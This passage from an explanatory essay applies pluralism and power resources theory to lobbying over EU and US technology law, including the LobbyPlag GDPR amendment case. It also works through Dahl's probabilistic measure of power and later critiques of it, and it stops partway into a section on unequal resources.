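# Power Resources Theory and Pluralism in the Study of Interest-Group Influence on Technology Regulation

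## Interest groups and the making of technology law

Interest groups are organisations, such as firms, trade associations, unions and campaign groups, that try to shape public policy without seeking office themselves. Many now work on the rules for personal data, online platforms and artificial intelligence. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) reports that by 2024 the technology sector was spending more on lobbying than the fossil fuel, pharmaceutical or defence industries in both the European Union and the United States. Political scientists can use two older theories to study who shapes these rules. Pluralism holds that political power is spread among many competing groups, none of which prevails across all issues. Power resources theory, which the sociologist Walter Korpi and others developed to explain welfare states, starts from the resources each side has. *David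 and Goliath* (Ruohonen, 2019) applies both theories to privacy lobbying in the EU.

Lobbying over the EU's data protection law gives the theories a specific case to explain. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in January 2012. A year later, as members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were tabling amendments, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems noticed that dozens of these repeated wording from papers by Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation. Some MEPs could not remember their own amendments, according to the campaigners' announcement, Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. The website LobbyPlag compared the amendments with the lobby papers and found 64 instances of identical text, The Daily Dot reported. For three British Conservative MEPs, between 22 and 26 per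 cent of their amendments contained lobby wording, according to Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020).

One clause in the Commission's draft illustrates the mechanism. It said that a person's consent would not justify the use of their data where there was a significant imbalance between that person and the company. Amazon and eBay wanted the clause deleted or weakened. Malcolm Harbour, one of the three Conservatives, tabled their text word for word in the Parliament's internal market committee, and other MEPs tabled the same text in the legal affairs and industry committees. The internal market committee then adopted the deletion in its formal opinion, according to EDRi's *Lobby groups take CTRL+V of data protection proposal* (2013). EDRi (European Digital Rights) is a network of privacy groups that took a side in the dispute.

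Companies had more passages copied, but privacy groups' wording also reached Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green MEP in charge of drafting the Parliament's report on the law, whose draft the lead committee would work from. *Albrecht's proposed health data research processing restrictions near-identical to EDRi lobby papers*, from the legal news service Out-Law, reports that his proposed restrictions on health research were almost identical to EDRi's and that his definition of profiling differed from EDRi's by one word.

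Robert Dahl, the leading pluralist, defined power as A getting B to do something B would not otherwise do. Matching text alone does not show whether an MEP would have proposed the same change anyway. Harbour told Hastings (2013), in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'*, that he had consulted widely and tabled the amendments he thought would best improve the law. If so, the companies supplied words for a position he already held. The case for power is stronger for a German MEP who, according to LobbyPlag founder Marco Maas, had no idea where the wording of an amendment had come from. Several MEPs also rewrote what they received. Some went further than the banks had asked and proposed abolishing the requirement for companies to appoint a data protection officer, while another gave the banks less than they wanted on data about criminal offences.

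Party loyalties lend some support to Harbour's version. Ruohonen reports that left-wing and Green MEPs mostly strengthened the draft while the other groups mostly weakened it, and notes earlier research in which lobbyists avoided legislators they knew to be unfriendly. A matching passage may therefore be better evidence of an alliance than of power. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, similarly complained at the time that a "laundry list" of copied amendments cannot replace an analysis of what each side wanted. Copied amendments also do not necessarily become law. Hildén (2021), in *Lobby In/Policy Out?*, traced key concepts in the finished law back to interest representatives, so some of their ideas did survive, but this does not show who gained on balance.

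### Resources, use and influence

Arguments about lobbying often confuse a group's resources, its use of them, and its influence. Resources include money, members, expertise, and control of a service that others rely on. Use is what the group does with them, such as sending a paper to an MEP. Influence is how much the group changes the result, compared with the law that would have passed without it. A company can have large resources and not use them, or spend heavily and change nothing. It can also gain without acting. Ruohonen points out that a display of vast resources may be enough to sway officials.

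A public dispute over LobbyPlag arose from this confusion. Maas told Fraczek (2013), in *Beholden to lobbies?*, that companies' influence was "much, much bigger" than that of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which he inferred from the number of copied passages. The political scientist Heike Klüver replied that she had compared the success of business and NGOs over 56 new laws and found no significant difference. Both could be right about what they had observed, because Maas had counted a form of use in one law, while Klüver had tried to measure influence across many.

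Pluralists study actual decisions to see who prevailed, then look for the resources that might explain that influence. Power resources theorists start instead with the resources actors hold before anyone acts, because these give one side a capacity to reward or punish the other even when no conflict is visible. Ruohonen chose the second approach because power as a relation is very hard to measure and resources are easier to count. He acknowledges that this choice sacrifices some depth and realism.

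Interest groups try to turn their resources into influence through inside and outside lobbying. Inside lobbying is direct contact with policymakers, through meetings, position papers, hearings or lunches. Outside lobbying mobilises the public to put pressure on policymakers, through media campaigns, demonstrations or appeals to a company's own customers. Gorwa and colleagues also count advertising and the funding of friendly research as outside lobbying. Groups often combine the two. A leaked company document showed that in 2020 Google planned both to approach senior Commission officials and to recruit third parties who would change the public story about a coming law.

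### Five European laws

The data protection law in the LobbyPlag case became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and governs how organisations may collect and use personal data. MEPs have now tabled more than 1,000 amendments to a proposed revision of the GDPR, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* scores the amendments by their effect on privacy. National governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

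The ePrivacy proposal of 2017 would have replaced a 2002 directive with newer rules on online tracking, cookies and the confidentiality of electronic messages. It never became law, and the European Commission gave formal notice of its withdrawal in October 2025 in *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). Campaigners such as EDRi, in *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025), blame advertising and telecoms companies and some member states. A method like LobbyPlag's can do little to test that charge, because a blocked law has no final text to compare with anyone's demands.

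The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) both date from 2022. The DSA requires platforms to be transparent and follow fair procedures when they moderate what their users post. The DMA uses competition policy tools to restrain the largest platforms, which other businesses depend on to reach customers.

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. In June 2026 the Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for an amendment that postpones parts of the Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

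### How an EU law is made

EU laws, and the lobbying over them, normally start with the Commission. The Commission opened a three-month public consultation on the DSA and DMA in June 2020, and the DSA part alone drew responses from 2,863 parties. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who handled much of the package, had already met Google, Microsoft and Facebook that January and February, and Google disclosed 33 meetings with the Commission over the year. When a trade association for holiday lets asked to see Vestager, her office said her diary was full and offered a more junior official. Officials have reason to meet companies because companies can supply technical knowledge that officials often lack.

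The Commission's rules require it to consult broadly, but how much they constrain it depends on the exceptions. In *By invitation only*, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) studied a set of sustainability laws that the Commission moved to weaken after limited, closed-door consultations in which large companies were over-represented. They warn that a pending revision of the rules would let a single commissioner grant exemptions from consultation. They work for Transparency International EU, which campaigns against such practices. Although their case does not concern technology law, technology proposals go through the same procedure.

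The draft then goes to the Parliament and to the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, and the two must agree on one text. In the Parliament, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, a lead committee appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts its report and speaks for the Parliament on the law. The other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs, and other committees may send opinions. Lobbyists target all of these people. The LobbyPlag amendments date from this stage, when the companies' wording went into the opinions of the other committees and EDRi's wording went into the rapporteur's draft. Lobbyists reach the Council through national governments, so a company with factories or data centres in a member state can lobby that state's government.

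Parliament and the Council do most of their bargaining in trilogues, informal meetings between their negotiators and the Commission's. The three institutions held 973 of them between 2019 and 2024 (Del Monte, 2025, *Understanding trilogue*). The negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the emerging compromise. The meetings are not public, and an EU court has criticised the lack of detailed and uniform minutes. Lobbyists have no seat, but they can try to influence those who do. Amazon's chief executive met the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, in 2022, which Gorwa and colleagues cite as an example of companies' efforts to sway key member states during the DSA trilogues. Parliament and the Council then vote on the result. MEPs can still propose changes before the vote, but any that pass reopen the negotiation.

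Interest groups have further chances to shape the AI Act after the vote, through the technical standards, guidelines and code of practice that accompany it. A high-risk system that meets official technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so whoever writes the standards decides a good part of what the law demands. The Commission gave that task to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose committees include industry experts. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, *AI Act*, 2025). The delay was one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, which will now apply in full only in August 2028. The Commission also issues guidelines on what the Act's terms mean and points companies to a code of practice for general-purpose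 models.

### How a US law is made

In the United States, any member of Congress may introduce a bill, and lobbyists often bring members a draft. The bill goes to a committee, whose chair largely controls whether it gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills die there. Committee members amend the remaining bills in a markup session, the nearest equivalent to the stage at which LobbyPlag found the copying. The House and Senate must then pass the same text. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 can block one. The President may sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. This process favours groups that want to prevent change, because they need to block a bill at only one stage.

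Federal agencies then write the detailed rules. An agency usually publishes a draft and invites written comments from anyone. It must respond to significant comments, and a company that dislikes the outcome can sue.

State legislatures pass laws in much the same way as Congress, with a governor in the President's place. Many sit for only part of the year and have small staffs, so they welcome bills drafted by outside groups. In some states, such as California, voters can also pass a law directly, which shifts the contest from lobbying legislators to advertising. Groups that lose in a state capital can ask Congress for a federal law that overrides the state's, or they can go to court. NetChoice, a trade group with large funding from technology companies, has challenged state laws regulating online platforms in court.

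### What lobbying registers record

Researchers get most of their figures on lobbying from public registers. The Parliament and the Commission opened the EU Transparency Register in 2011, and by 2019 it listed more than 12,000 organisations and individuals. Each entry gives the registrant's goals, its yearly spending on EU lobbying (often as a range), the number of people involved and the associations it belongs to. Registration was voluntary at first. In 2021 the Council joined the scheme, and the institutions made registration a condition of certain kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners. The Commission also publishes lists of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, so outsiders can count how many meetings a company such as Google has had.

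These entries need careful reading because the spending figure covers all of a registrant's EU lobbying and is not divided by law. In Ruohonen's sample of organisations with a declared interest in privacy, the largest budget among companies and business associations, about €6.7 million, belonged to Insurance Europe, which also lobbies on many other issues. Registrants report their own numbers, and enforcement is weak. Companies can also fund lobbying through other organisations. Allied for Startups campaigned on the DSA on behalf of small firms while receiving funding from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Spending on outside lobbying can also exceed the declared sum. In 2021 Amazon spent more than €8 million on a print campaign in German newspapers, over twice its spending on inside lobbying in Brussels that year.

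In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and organisations that employ their own lobbyists, to register with Congress once their activity passes set thresholds. They file quarterly reports listing their lobbying income or spending, the issues and often the bill numbers, the names of the lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. These reports link lobbying to particular bills more closely than the EU's spending figures do. But filers need not name the officials their lobbyists met, and the Act's definition of a lobbying contact excludes messages spread through the mass media. The Federal Election Commission records donations to federal candidates separately, and each state keeps a lobbying register under its own rules, so totals from two states may not be comparable.

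US lobbyists do not have to report whether their client supported or opposed a bill. To find this out, researchers depend on position papers, consultation responses and documents that officials release on request. LobbyPlag's comparisons drew on lobby papers that worried MEPs had leaked.

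## Dahl's definition of power as a relation

Dahl's 1957 article *The Concept of Power* begins with two street scenes. In the first, a man on a corner commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but people would think him mad if he took the credit, because the drivers would have kept right anyway. In the second, a policeman at a junction where most traffic goes straight ahead orders the cars to turn, and they do. Dahl drew his definition from this contrast: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. When a company's wording appears in an MEP's amendment, the company may have changed what the MEP proposed, or the MEP may have been going to propose the same thing anyway.

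Dahl defines power as a relation between people, who may act as individuals, groups, offices or governments. In his view, saying that the US president has power over Congress is true but not very useful without specifying the base, means, scope and amount of that power. The base is everything the president can draw on to affect what members of Congress do, such as jobs to hand out, the veto, popularity with voters and personal charm. The base has no effect until the president uses it, and the means are the ways of using it, such as promising a job, threatening a veto or appealing to the public. The scope consists of Congress's responses, such as passing a bill or holding hearings. The amount is a probability. For example, there might be a nine in ten chance that the Senate will let a veto stand if the president promises judgeships to five key senators. The same president might have no power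 at all with a different means or scope.

In lobbying, the base is a group's resources, the means are its use of them, and the scope and amount together describe its influence. (Dahl used "power" and "influence" interchangeably in this article.) Dahl valued research on bases, but only because actors with different bases are likely to get different responses. He wrote that anyone who could observe the responses directly would not need to look at the bases to compare two actors' power.

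### The measure M

Dahl turned the definition into arithmetic with two probabilities. Call p1 the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p2 the probability that B responds in that way if A does not act. The amount of A's power is the difference:

M = p1 − p2

Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of voting to raise taxes if the president appeals for it on national television, and a 0.1 chance if the president does not. Then M is 0.3.

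Dahl's other example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, then p1 equals p2, M is zero, and Dahl has no power over Jones's holiday reading by that means. If Dahl then threatens to fail Jones in his course and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. Only the means has changed. This calculation is valid only if nothing else relevant in Jones's life changed at the same time.

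M ranges from 1 to −1. It is 1 when A always gets B to do something B would never do otherwise, and 0 when B's response is statistically independent of what A does. When M is negative, A has what Dahl called negative power. In his example, a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request always makes the son go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed. Lobbying can backfire in the same way if legislators resent it.

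Two further conditions help rule out false cases. A's action must come before B's response, however short the gap. Dahl imagined a company president whose senior managers instantly obey every new policy, until someone discovers that the head of sales had proposed each one to him first. There must also be some connection between A and B, or at least an opportunity for one. The LobbyPlag evidence supports both conditions, since MEPs had received the companies' papers before they tabled the matching amendments, but it contains no estimate of p2.

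### An invented example: the privacy amendment

Take an invented case, with invented numbers throughout. A trade association of online advertisers wants a parliamentary committee to add an exemption to a privacy law. Its base is its budget and its technical staff. Its means are a draft amendment and a round of meetings. The scope is a single response, the committee's vote for the exemption. The association lobbies, the committee votes yes, and the chance of that result, given the lobbying, was 0.7. The association's power then depends entirely on the chance without the lobbying:

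| Chance without lobbying (p2) | M = 0.7 − p2 | What the lobbying did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | Turned a likely defeat into a likely win |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | Added a little to a majority that already existed |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | Put off some members who would have voted yes |

A researcher would find the same draft, meetings and vote in all three rows. The missing number is always p2, because it concerns a course of events that did not happen.

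Comparing many committees solves this problem only if the committees the association lobbies and those it avoids were alike to begin with. Suppose that 14 of 20 committees adopt the exemption after the association lobbies them, and only 4 of 20 adopt it where the association stays away. The proportions are 0.7 and 0.2, so the apparent M is 0.5. But lobbyists choose where to go and, as Ruohonen notes, may avoid unfriendly legislators. If the association picked committees that were already on its side, perhaps 13 of those 20 would have adopted the exemption anyway. The right p2 would then be 0.65 rather than 0.2, and the true M would be 0.05.

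The value of p2 also depends on what everyone else does. Suppose the exemption has a 0.5 chance if nobody lobbies, a 0.5 chance if both the advertisers' association and the privacy groups lobby, and a 0.1 chance if only the privacy groups lobby. Dahl's rule is to hold everything else fixed, so the association's M against active opponents is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Heavy spending may therefore be preventing a loss even when the odds are the same as if nobody had lobbied, which an observer might mistake for neither side having any power.

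### Comparing like with like

Ranking two actors by power is harder than measuring the power of one, because there may be no common scale. Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left for New York. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought no one could say who had more power, since there is no valid way to combine the number of people, the kinds of response and the change in probability. Winning over 49 undergraduates is likewise not equal to winning over 49 senators. Researchers can use M to rank people only when the actors, the means, the respondents and the responses are all comparable. Dahl offered no general test of comparability, and left researchers to justify what they treated as comparable by the purpose of each study.

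He used this requirement against the best-known study of local power at the time, the sociologist Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953). Hunter had studied Atlanta, which he called "Regional City". According to *Atlanta*, by the sociologist G. William Domhoff, Hunter gave 14 well-informed residents lists containing 175 names of prominent people, kept the 40 who got the most votes, and interviewed 27 of them. Among other things, he asked which ten of the 40 they would choose to decide on a project before the community. From the answers, Hunter inferred that a small group, mostly businessmen, made the key decisions and that a larger middle group carried them out.

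Dahl objected that the question lumped all projects together. Hunter might have got different names if he had asked separately about local taxes, schools and attracting new industry. His results were equally consistent with a small group prevailing on nearly everything and with different leaders being strong on different issues. A year later, in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Dahl (1958) added that believers in a hidden elite could state their theory in a form that was almost impossible to disprove. Domhoff quotes Dahl's complaint that neither Hunter nor C. Wright Mills, who had described a national elite, had "seriously attempted to examine an array of specific cases".

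Domhoff thinks Hunter was right and Dahl was unfair. Hunter himself doubted that power in Atlanta formed a single pyramid, and reported that the banking crowd might lead on one issue and the utilities crowd on another. When the political scientist M. Kent Jennings studied Atlanta again in 1964, he found 23 of Hunter's top 27 names. He judged that most people with a reputation for influence did have influence in one or more issue areas, so reputation was a decent guide to who mattered.

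Reputation was a poorer guide to scope, and Hunter's own interviews support Dahl on this. The leaders' choice changed with the question. A majority named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the city's most important leader, but 21 of the 27 wanted the chairman of Georgia Power & Light to head a new policy committee, because the Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national politics. The leaders also had a narrow view of the city's issues. When asked for the two most important, 23 of 26 named a business association's plan for the city's growth, while black leaders named schools and housing. The businessmen may well have dominated decisions about growth, but their reputation does not show how they would have done in a dispute over schools. Anyone who ranks "the most powerful tech lobbyists" without naming a law similarly risks assuming that influence over one issue extends to others.

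### Ranking the Senate

Dahl and his colleagues James March and D. Nasatir studied the 34 US senators who had served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. They ranked the senators by their power on foreign policy and, separately, on tax and economic policy.

The ideal data would give the probability that the Senate passes a bill when a particular senator works for it, when he works against it, and when he does nothing. His power as a supporter is the "for" figure minus the "nothing" figure. His power as an opponent is the "nothing" figure minus the "against" figure. Adding the two cancels the "nothing" figure and leaves "for" minus "against". This was convenient, because nobody had a record of what senators did before a vote. The researchers had only the votes, so they treated a yes vote as work for the bill and a no vote as work against it.

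They then compared senators in pairs. One senator outranked another if the Senate passed bills more often when he was for them and his rival against than when the positions were reversed. Of 561 possible pairs they tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for tax. The number of senators in each combination of ranks was as follows:

| | High on foreign policy | Medium on foreign policy | Low on foreign policy |
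|---|---|---|---|
| High on tax | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium on tax | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Low on tax | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Only George, Hoey and Maybank ranked high on both tax and foreign policy. If the two rankings were unrelated, about four senators would have done so by chance. A committee seat seems to have mattered in that committee's own field. Five of the six senators with at least five years on the Finance Committee ranked high on tax, and none of the six who had served as long on the Foreign Relations Committee ranked low on foreign policy. A single ranking of senators by power would have hidden nearly all of these patterns.

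But Dahl went on to explain that the numbers may not measure power at all. A senator could take no position in advance, guess how the majority will vote and vote the same way. If he always guessed right, he would go to the top of the ranking, even though the Senate has power over him. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A special case is the satellite, who follows one strong colleague. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey copied George, but if Hoey had, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anyone.

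Dahl's remedy was to count the chameleon as doing nothing and use only the occasions when a senator actually worked for or against a bill. This solves the problem in principle, but it requires observations of senators before the votes, which he thought would probably never exist in large numbers. If they did not exist for a body as visible as the Senate, he doubted they would exist for others.

Even with those observations, the remedy would be incomplete. Suppose a senator works hard and sincerely for bills that would pass anyway and against bills that would fail anyway. He is not a chameleon, but his "for" figure is close to 1 and his "against" figure is close to zero, so he ranks at the top without having changed any outcome. The "nothing" figure cancels only if it is the same for the bills he supports and the bills he opposes. For him it is high for the bills he supports and low for those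 he opposes, so the missing number was still needed. Preference attainment, which measures lobbying success by comparing what a group asked for with what the final law says, has the same weakness, because a group that asks only for what is coming anyway will score well.

Macrae and Price (1959) soon returned to the difficulty of defining power in measurable terms in *Scale positions and "power" in the senate*. Dahl had ended his article with an imaginary dialogue about this difficulty. A researcher who trusts only what can be measured proposes to replace the word "power" with "Power 1", "Power 2" and so on, one for each method. The theorist grants that the ideal data will often be missing, but wants to keep M as a standard so that researchers who must use a defective measure at least know how it is defective. The chameleon example supports the theorist, since nobody could have identified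 the flaw in the Senate ranking without comparing it with M.

### Power and luck

The friendly committee in the invented example raises the question in the title of an article by the philosopher Brian Barry, "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions of luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and of decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. When A wants the response in question, luck is p2 and decisiveness is M. An advertising association is mostly lucky if the committee has a 0.65 chance of passing the association's exemption unprompted.

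Barry held that an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome, so its power depends on how it would do against many different sets of opponents, not on whether it was decisive on one occasion. A small M with a friendly committee is therefore not evidence that an association is weak. If p2 is already 0.65, M cannot exceed 0.35 however strong the association is, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The same association might raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 with a hostile committee.

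The political scientist Keith Dowding extended the idea to whole classes of people. He argued that owners of capital are "systematically lucky" because elected governments with short time horizons will not abolish capitalism, so owners get much of what they want without acting. Owners may also be powerful, but only if they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

Lukes and Haglund reject this use of "luck". Politicians' chances of re-election depend on how investors behave, so investors constrain politicians simply by going about their business. Luck also does not explain why the same people benefit again and again. Countries with long social democratic histories, such as those of Scandinavia, distribute income quite differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests that political choices made the difference. Dowding's test is still useful, because researchers who apply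 it must look at cases where opinion has turned against an industry. But Lukes and Haglund are right that time matters. If a company spends ten years funding friendly research and the committee then favours its exemption, M for the final month of lobbying will be small and p2 will be large, partly because of the company's earlier efforts. An estimate of power therefore needs a starting date, and if that date is too late, researchers will mistake the effects of past power for luck.

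### Riker's objection

William Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared Dahl's measure with four other formal definitions and found that the five had at least four different meanings. Dahl's measure concerns one actor's power over another, while the definition Riker preferred, by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, concerns control over outcomes. Shapley and Shubik imagined the members of a voting body joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. A member's power is the share of those orders in which that member's vote turns the coalition into a majority. In a body of three members with 50, 49 and 1 votes, the shares are two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth, so the member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with one.

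These shares always add up to one, so power never disappears, although it can on Dahl's measure. Riker imagined three people who had equal chances to affect an outcome but no ability to affect one another. Shapley and Shubik's measure would give each of them a third of the power, while Dahl's M would be zero for every pair. Riker traced the difference to two ideas of cause. One is like a recipe, such as heating iron to make it glow. The other is a full account of the conditions that were necessary and sufficient for the result. M uses the first idea, since it measures the effect of adding one factor while everything else stays fixed. Riker admitted that his first impulse was to banish the word "power", but he settled for asking scholars to state which idea of cause they were using, and for a definition based on outcomes.

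Dahl allowed the respondent to be a whole body, as in the Senate study, which makes Riker's three-person example less damaging. Each of the three people could have a positive M over the group's decision and an M of zero over the other two. The point about recipes is harder to answer, as the LobbyPlag case shows. Amazon and eBay both wanted the same clause on consent deleted or weakened. If either company's lobbying would have been enough by itself, removing only one company's lobbying changes nothing, so each has an M of zero. Removing both might have saved the clause. A researcher who measures companies one at a time could find no power in a successful campaign, so companies with the same demand need to be measured together as well as individually.

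### Power without an action

A legislator may drop a proposal because she expects a large company to fight it, before the company has done anything. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in 1937 as the rule of anticipated reactions. This behavior is a problem for the original M, which is the difference between what B does when A acts and what B does when A does not. The legislator (B) drops the proposal whether or not the company (A) acts, so M is zero.

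Baldwin reports in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl changed his definition in 1976 to deal with this, after his student Jack Nagel published a book on the subject. In the new version, A's preferences, rather than A's actions, lead to the change in B's behaviour. The comparison is now between what the legislator does when the company wants the proposal dropped and what she would do if the company did not want that. This covers Ruohonen's case of officials swayed by a mere display of resources. It also makes p2 harder to estimate, because researchers can sometimes observe a committee that no company has lobbied, but they will seldom find a large advertising company with no objection to privacy rules. Philip Pettit, in *Dahl's power and republican freedom* (2008), likewise thought the analysis sound after minor corrections, provided that it covers more than one-off acts with one-off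 effects.

Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, criticizes the wording of Dahl's definition as circular, because saying that A "can" get B to do something already means that A has the power to do so. The formula M avoids the word "can", but Parietti would reply that a test for detecting power is still not an account of what power is. For research on lobbying, the test is more useful than such an account because the difficulty is detecting power.

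Baldwin believes that most critics mistake one practical measure from Dahl's later study of New Haven, the ability to start or veto proposals, for his whole concept of power. Dahl used six such measures in that study. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued that Dahl had overlooked control of the political agenda, never cited the 1957 article. In an earlier article, *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015), Baldwin also argued that Dahl's concept implies nothing about what B prefers, does not require compulsion, and does not assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. The 1957 text supports him on these points. For example, an association that gives a grateful MEP a better-drafted clause has power over her amendment if she would not otherwise have tabled it.

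Baldwin's argument about intention is weaker. Steven Lukes had complained that the 1957 definition is so broad that it includes accidental influence. Baldwin answers that to "get" someone to do something implies a purpose. But Dahl wrote that M is independent of A's intent, and the father whose request to mow the lawn sends his son to the swimming pool instead did not intend that result. According to Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist Dennis Wrong ruled out accidental success by limiting power to effects that are "intended and foreseen". Under Dahl's formula, a company whose clumsy campaign provokes a stricter privacy law has affected that law just as the campaigners who wanted it have, but the company's effect has a negative sign.

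## Pluralism: many groups and dispersed resources

Pluralism began as a theory of groups. In *The Process of Government* (1908), the American political scientist Arthur Bentley argued that politics consists of groups pressing on one another. He wrote partly against Karl Marx, who had treated the division between owners and workers as the central one. *Neo-Pluralism* (Manley, 1983) describes Bentley's image of society as a ball cut by an unlimited number of planes, each dividing people in a different way, such as by race, religion or language. No single plane divides the whole adequately. Because the same person belongs to many groups, Bentley expected compromise between groups to be more common than conflict between classes.

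David Truman developed the idea in *The Governmental Process* (1951). He used overlapping memberships to explain why appeals to class had little effect on groups such as Catholics, whose members also had other loyalties. A leader who pushes hard for one position risks losing members whose other groups want something else. Truman also described potential groups, people who share an interest but will organise only if someone threatens it. Internet users who have never thought about data protection are a potential group, and a politician may take account of them before they organise.

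Neither book showed who actually prevails when groups disagree. Dahl tried to find out in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of one American city.

### The New Haven study

New Haven, Connecticut, where Dahl taught at Yale University, had about 160,000 people. Nearly every adult could vote, but other resources were distributed very unequally. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, most of them corporations, made up fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers but held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's land and buildings. Dahl wanted to know whether those with the most wealth also ran the city.

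Until about 1840, a few old families in New Haven held the wealth, the education, the leading positions in the church and the public offices. Dahl called this cumulative inequality, because someone much better off in one resource was usually better off in almost every other. Industrialists then took over the wealth and the offices, while the old families kept their social standing. Later, politicians from immigrant families, who had little money or standing, won office because they were popular with voters, and this gave them city jobs to hand out. Resources were still unequal, but different groups now held different ones.

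To check this, Dahl drew up two lists. His 231 "social notables" were families who had attended the city's debutante ball in any of three years. His 238 "economic notables" were heads of corporations with large properties in the city, other big property owners, people with several directorships, and all the directors of local banks. Only 24 people were on both lists.

Dahl and his assistants then reconstructed decisions in three issue areas, largely from interviews with people who had taken part. They looked for whoever had successfully started a proposal or vetoed one, which Dahl called direct influence. The issues were party nominations, public education and urban renewal, a federal programme that paid cities to clear "slum" land and resell it. Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, summarises the results before attacking them:

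| Issue area | Who prevailed | Part played by the notables |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations for mayor | Leaders within the two parties | None that Dahl could find |
| Public education (eight decisions, 1953–59) | Mayor Richard Lee and his appointees on the Board of Education | No economic notables and a handful of social notables |
| Urban renewal | Lee and his aides | 27 times as many as chance would predict, but only a tenth of all participants |

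Many of the notables involved in urban renewal sat on an advisory committee that, in Dahl's view, did little more than approve the mayor's plans. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of Dahl's book, observes that the leaders differed from one issue to the next and that the mayor was the common link between them. Before Mayor Lee's election in 1953, separate sets of leaders had run their own fields and mostly left one another alone. Dahl rejected the idea that businessmen were secretly in charge because none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed had hinted at it.

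His measure counts successful proposals, so it can give the proposer too much credit, which matters for research on lobbying. *Power in New Haven* (1972) gives the example of Sidney Silverman, a British MP whose bill to abolish hanging was heading for failure until the government rearranged parliamentary business to let it pass. The measure can also miss the people behind the proposer. In the data protection case, it would credit the deletion of the consent clause to Malcolm Harbour, who tabled the amendment, and not to Amazon or eBay, who wrote it.

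### The argument in premises

Dahl never defined pluralism in one place, but the argument of his book comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can influence government with many kinds of resource, such as money, votes, expertise, popularity and public office.
2. Some people hold far more of each resource than others do, but those who have much of one often have little of another. Dahl called this noncumulative inequality.
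3. Most people have political resources that they do not ordinarily use, known as slack, and can use them when provoked.
4. Elected politicians anticipate how voters will react and adjust their policies in advance.

Therefore no single group prevails on all issues.

The pluralist conclusion allows a great deal of inequality, because one group can win every decision in its own field as long as other groups win elsewhere. A city or country could still be pluralist in this sense if technology companies always won on privacy and always lost on housing. The claim that technology regulation is itself pluralist is stronger. It means that competing groups win within that field, so the premises have to hold there too.

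### Many kinds of resource

New Haven's immigrant politicians are Dahl's best evidence that money is not the only useful resource. Ruohonen adds legitimacy, knowledge, prestige and charisma. This premise holds in privacy policy if at least one resource other than money can change a law or its application. The right to bring a complaint is one such resource. Max Schrems was a law student when he began the case that led the EU's highest court to strike down the Safe Harbour arrangement in 2015. Companies had used the arrangement to send Europeans' data to the United States. Expertise is another such resource, since EDRi's wording reached the rapporteur's draft of the GDPR.

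But money can buy some of the other resources. For example, a company can hire lawyers, engineers and former officials. Ruohonen quotes Korpi's view that actors can derive further power resources from basic ones. If money could buy every resource, it would not matter how many kinds there were.

Pluralists can reply that money does not easily win voters' support. Wolfinger's (1971) *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* cites a study of Seattle by Delbert Miller, who had identified a "power structure" of big businessmen there. The most important issue during Miller's research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have weakened unions. Most of the leading businessmen favoured it but were afraid to say so in public, and it was defeated. In AI policy, the equivalent would be a proposal that the richest companies want but are afraid to defend in public. Companies have much less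 to fear when the matter is too technical for the public to follow.

### Unequal resources in different hands

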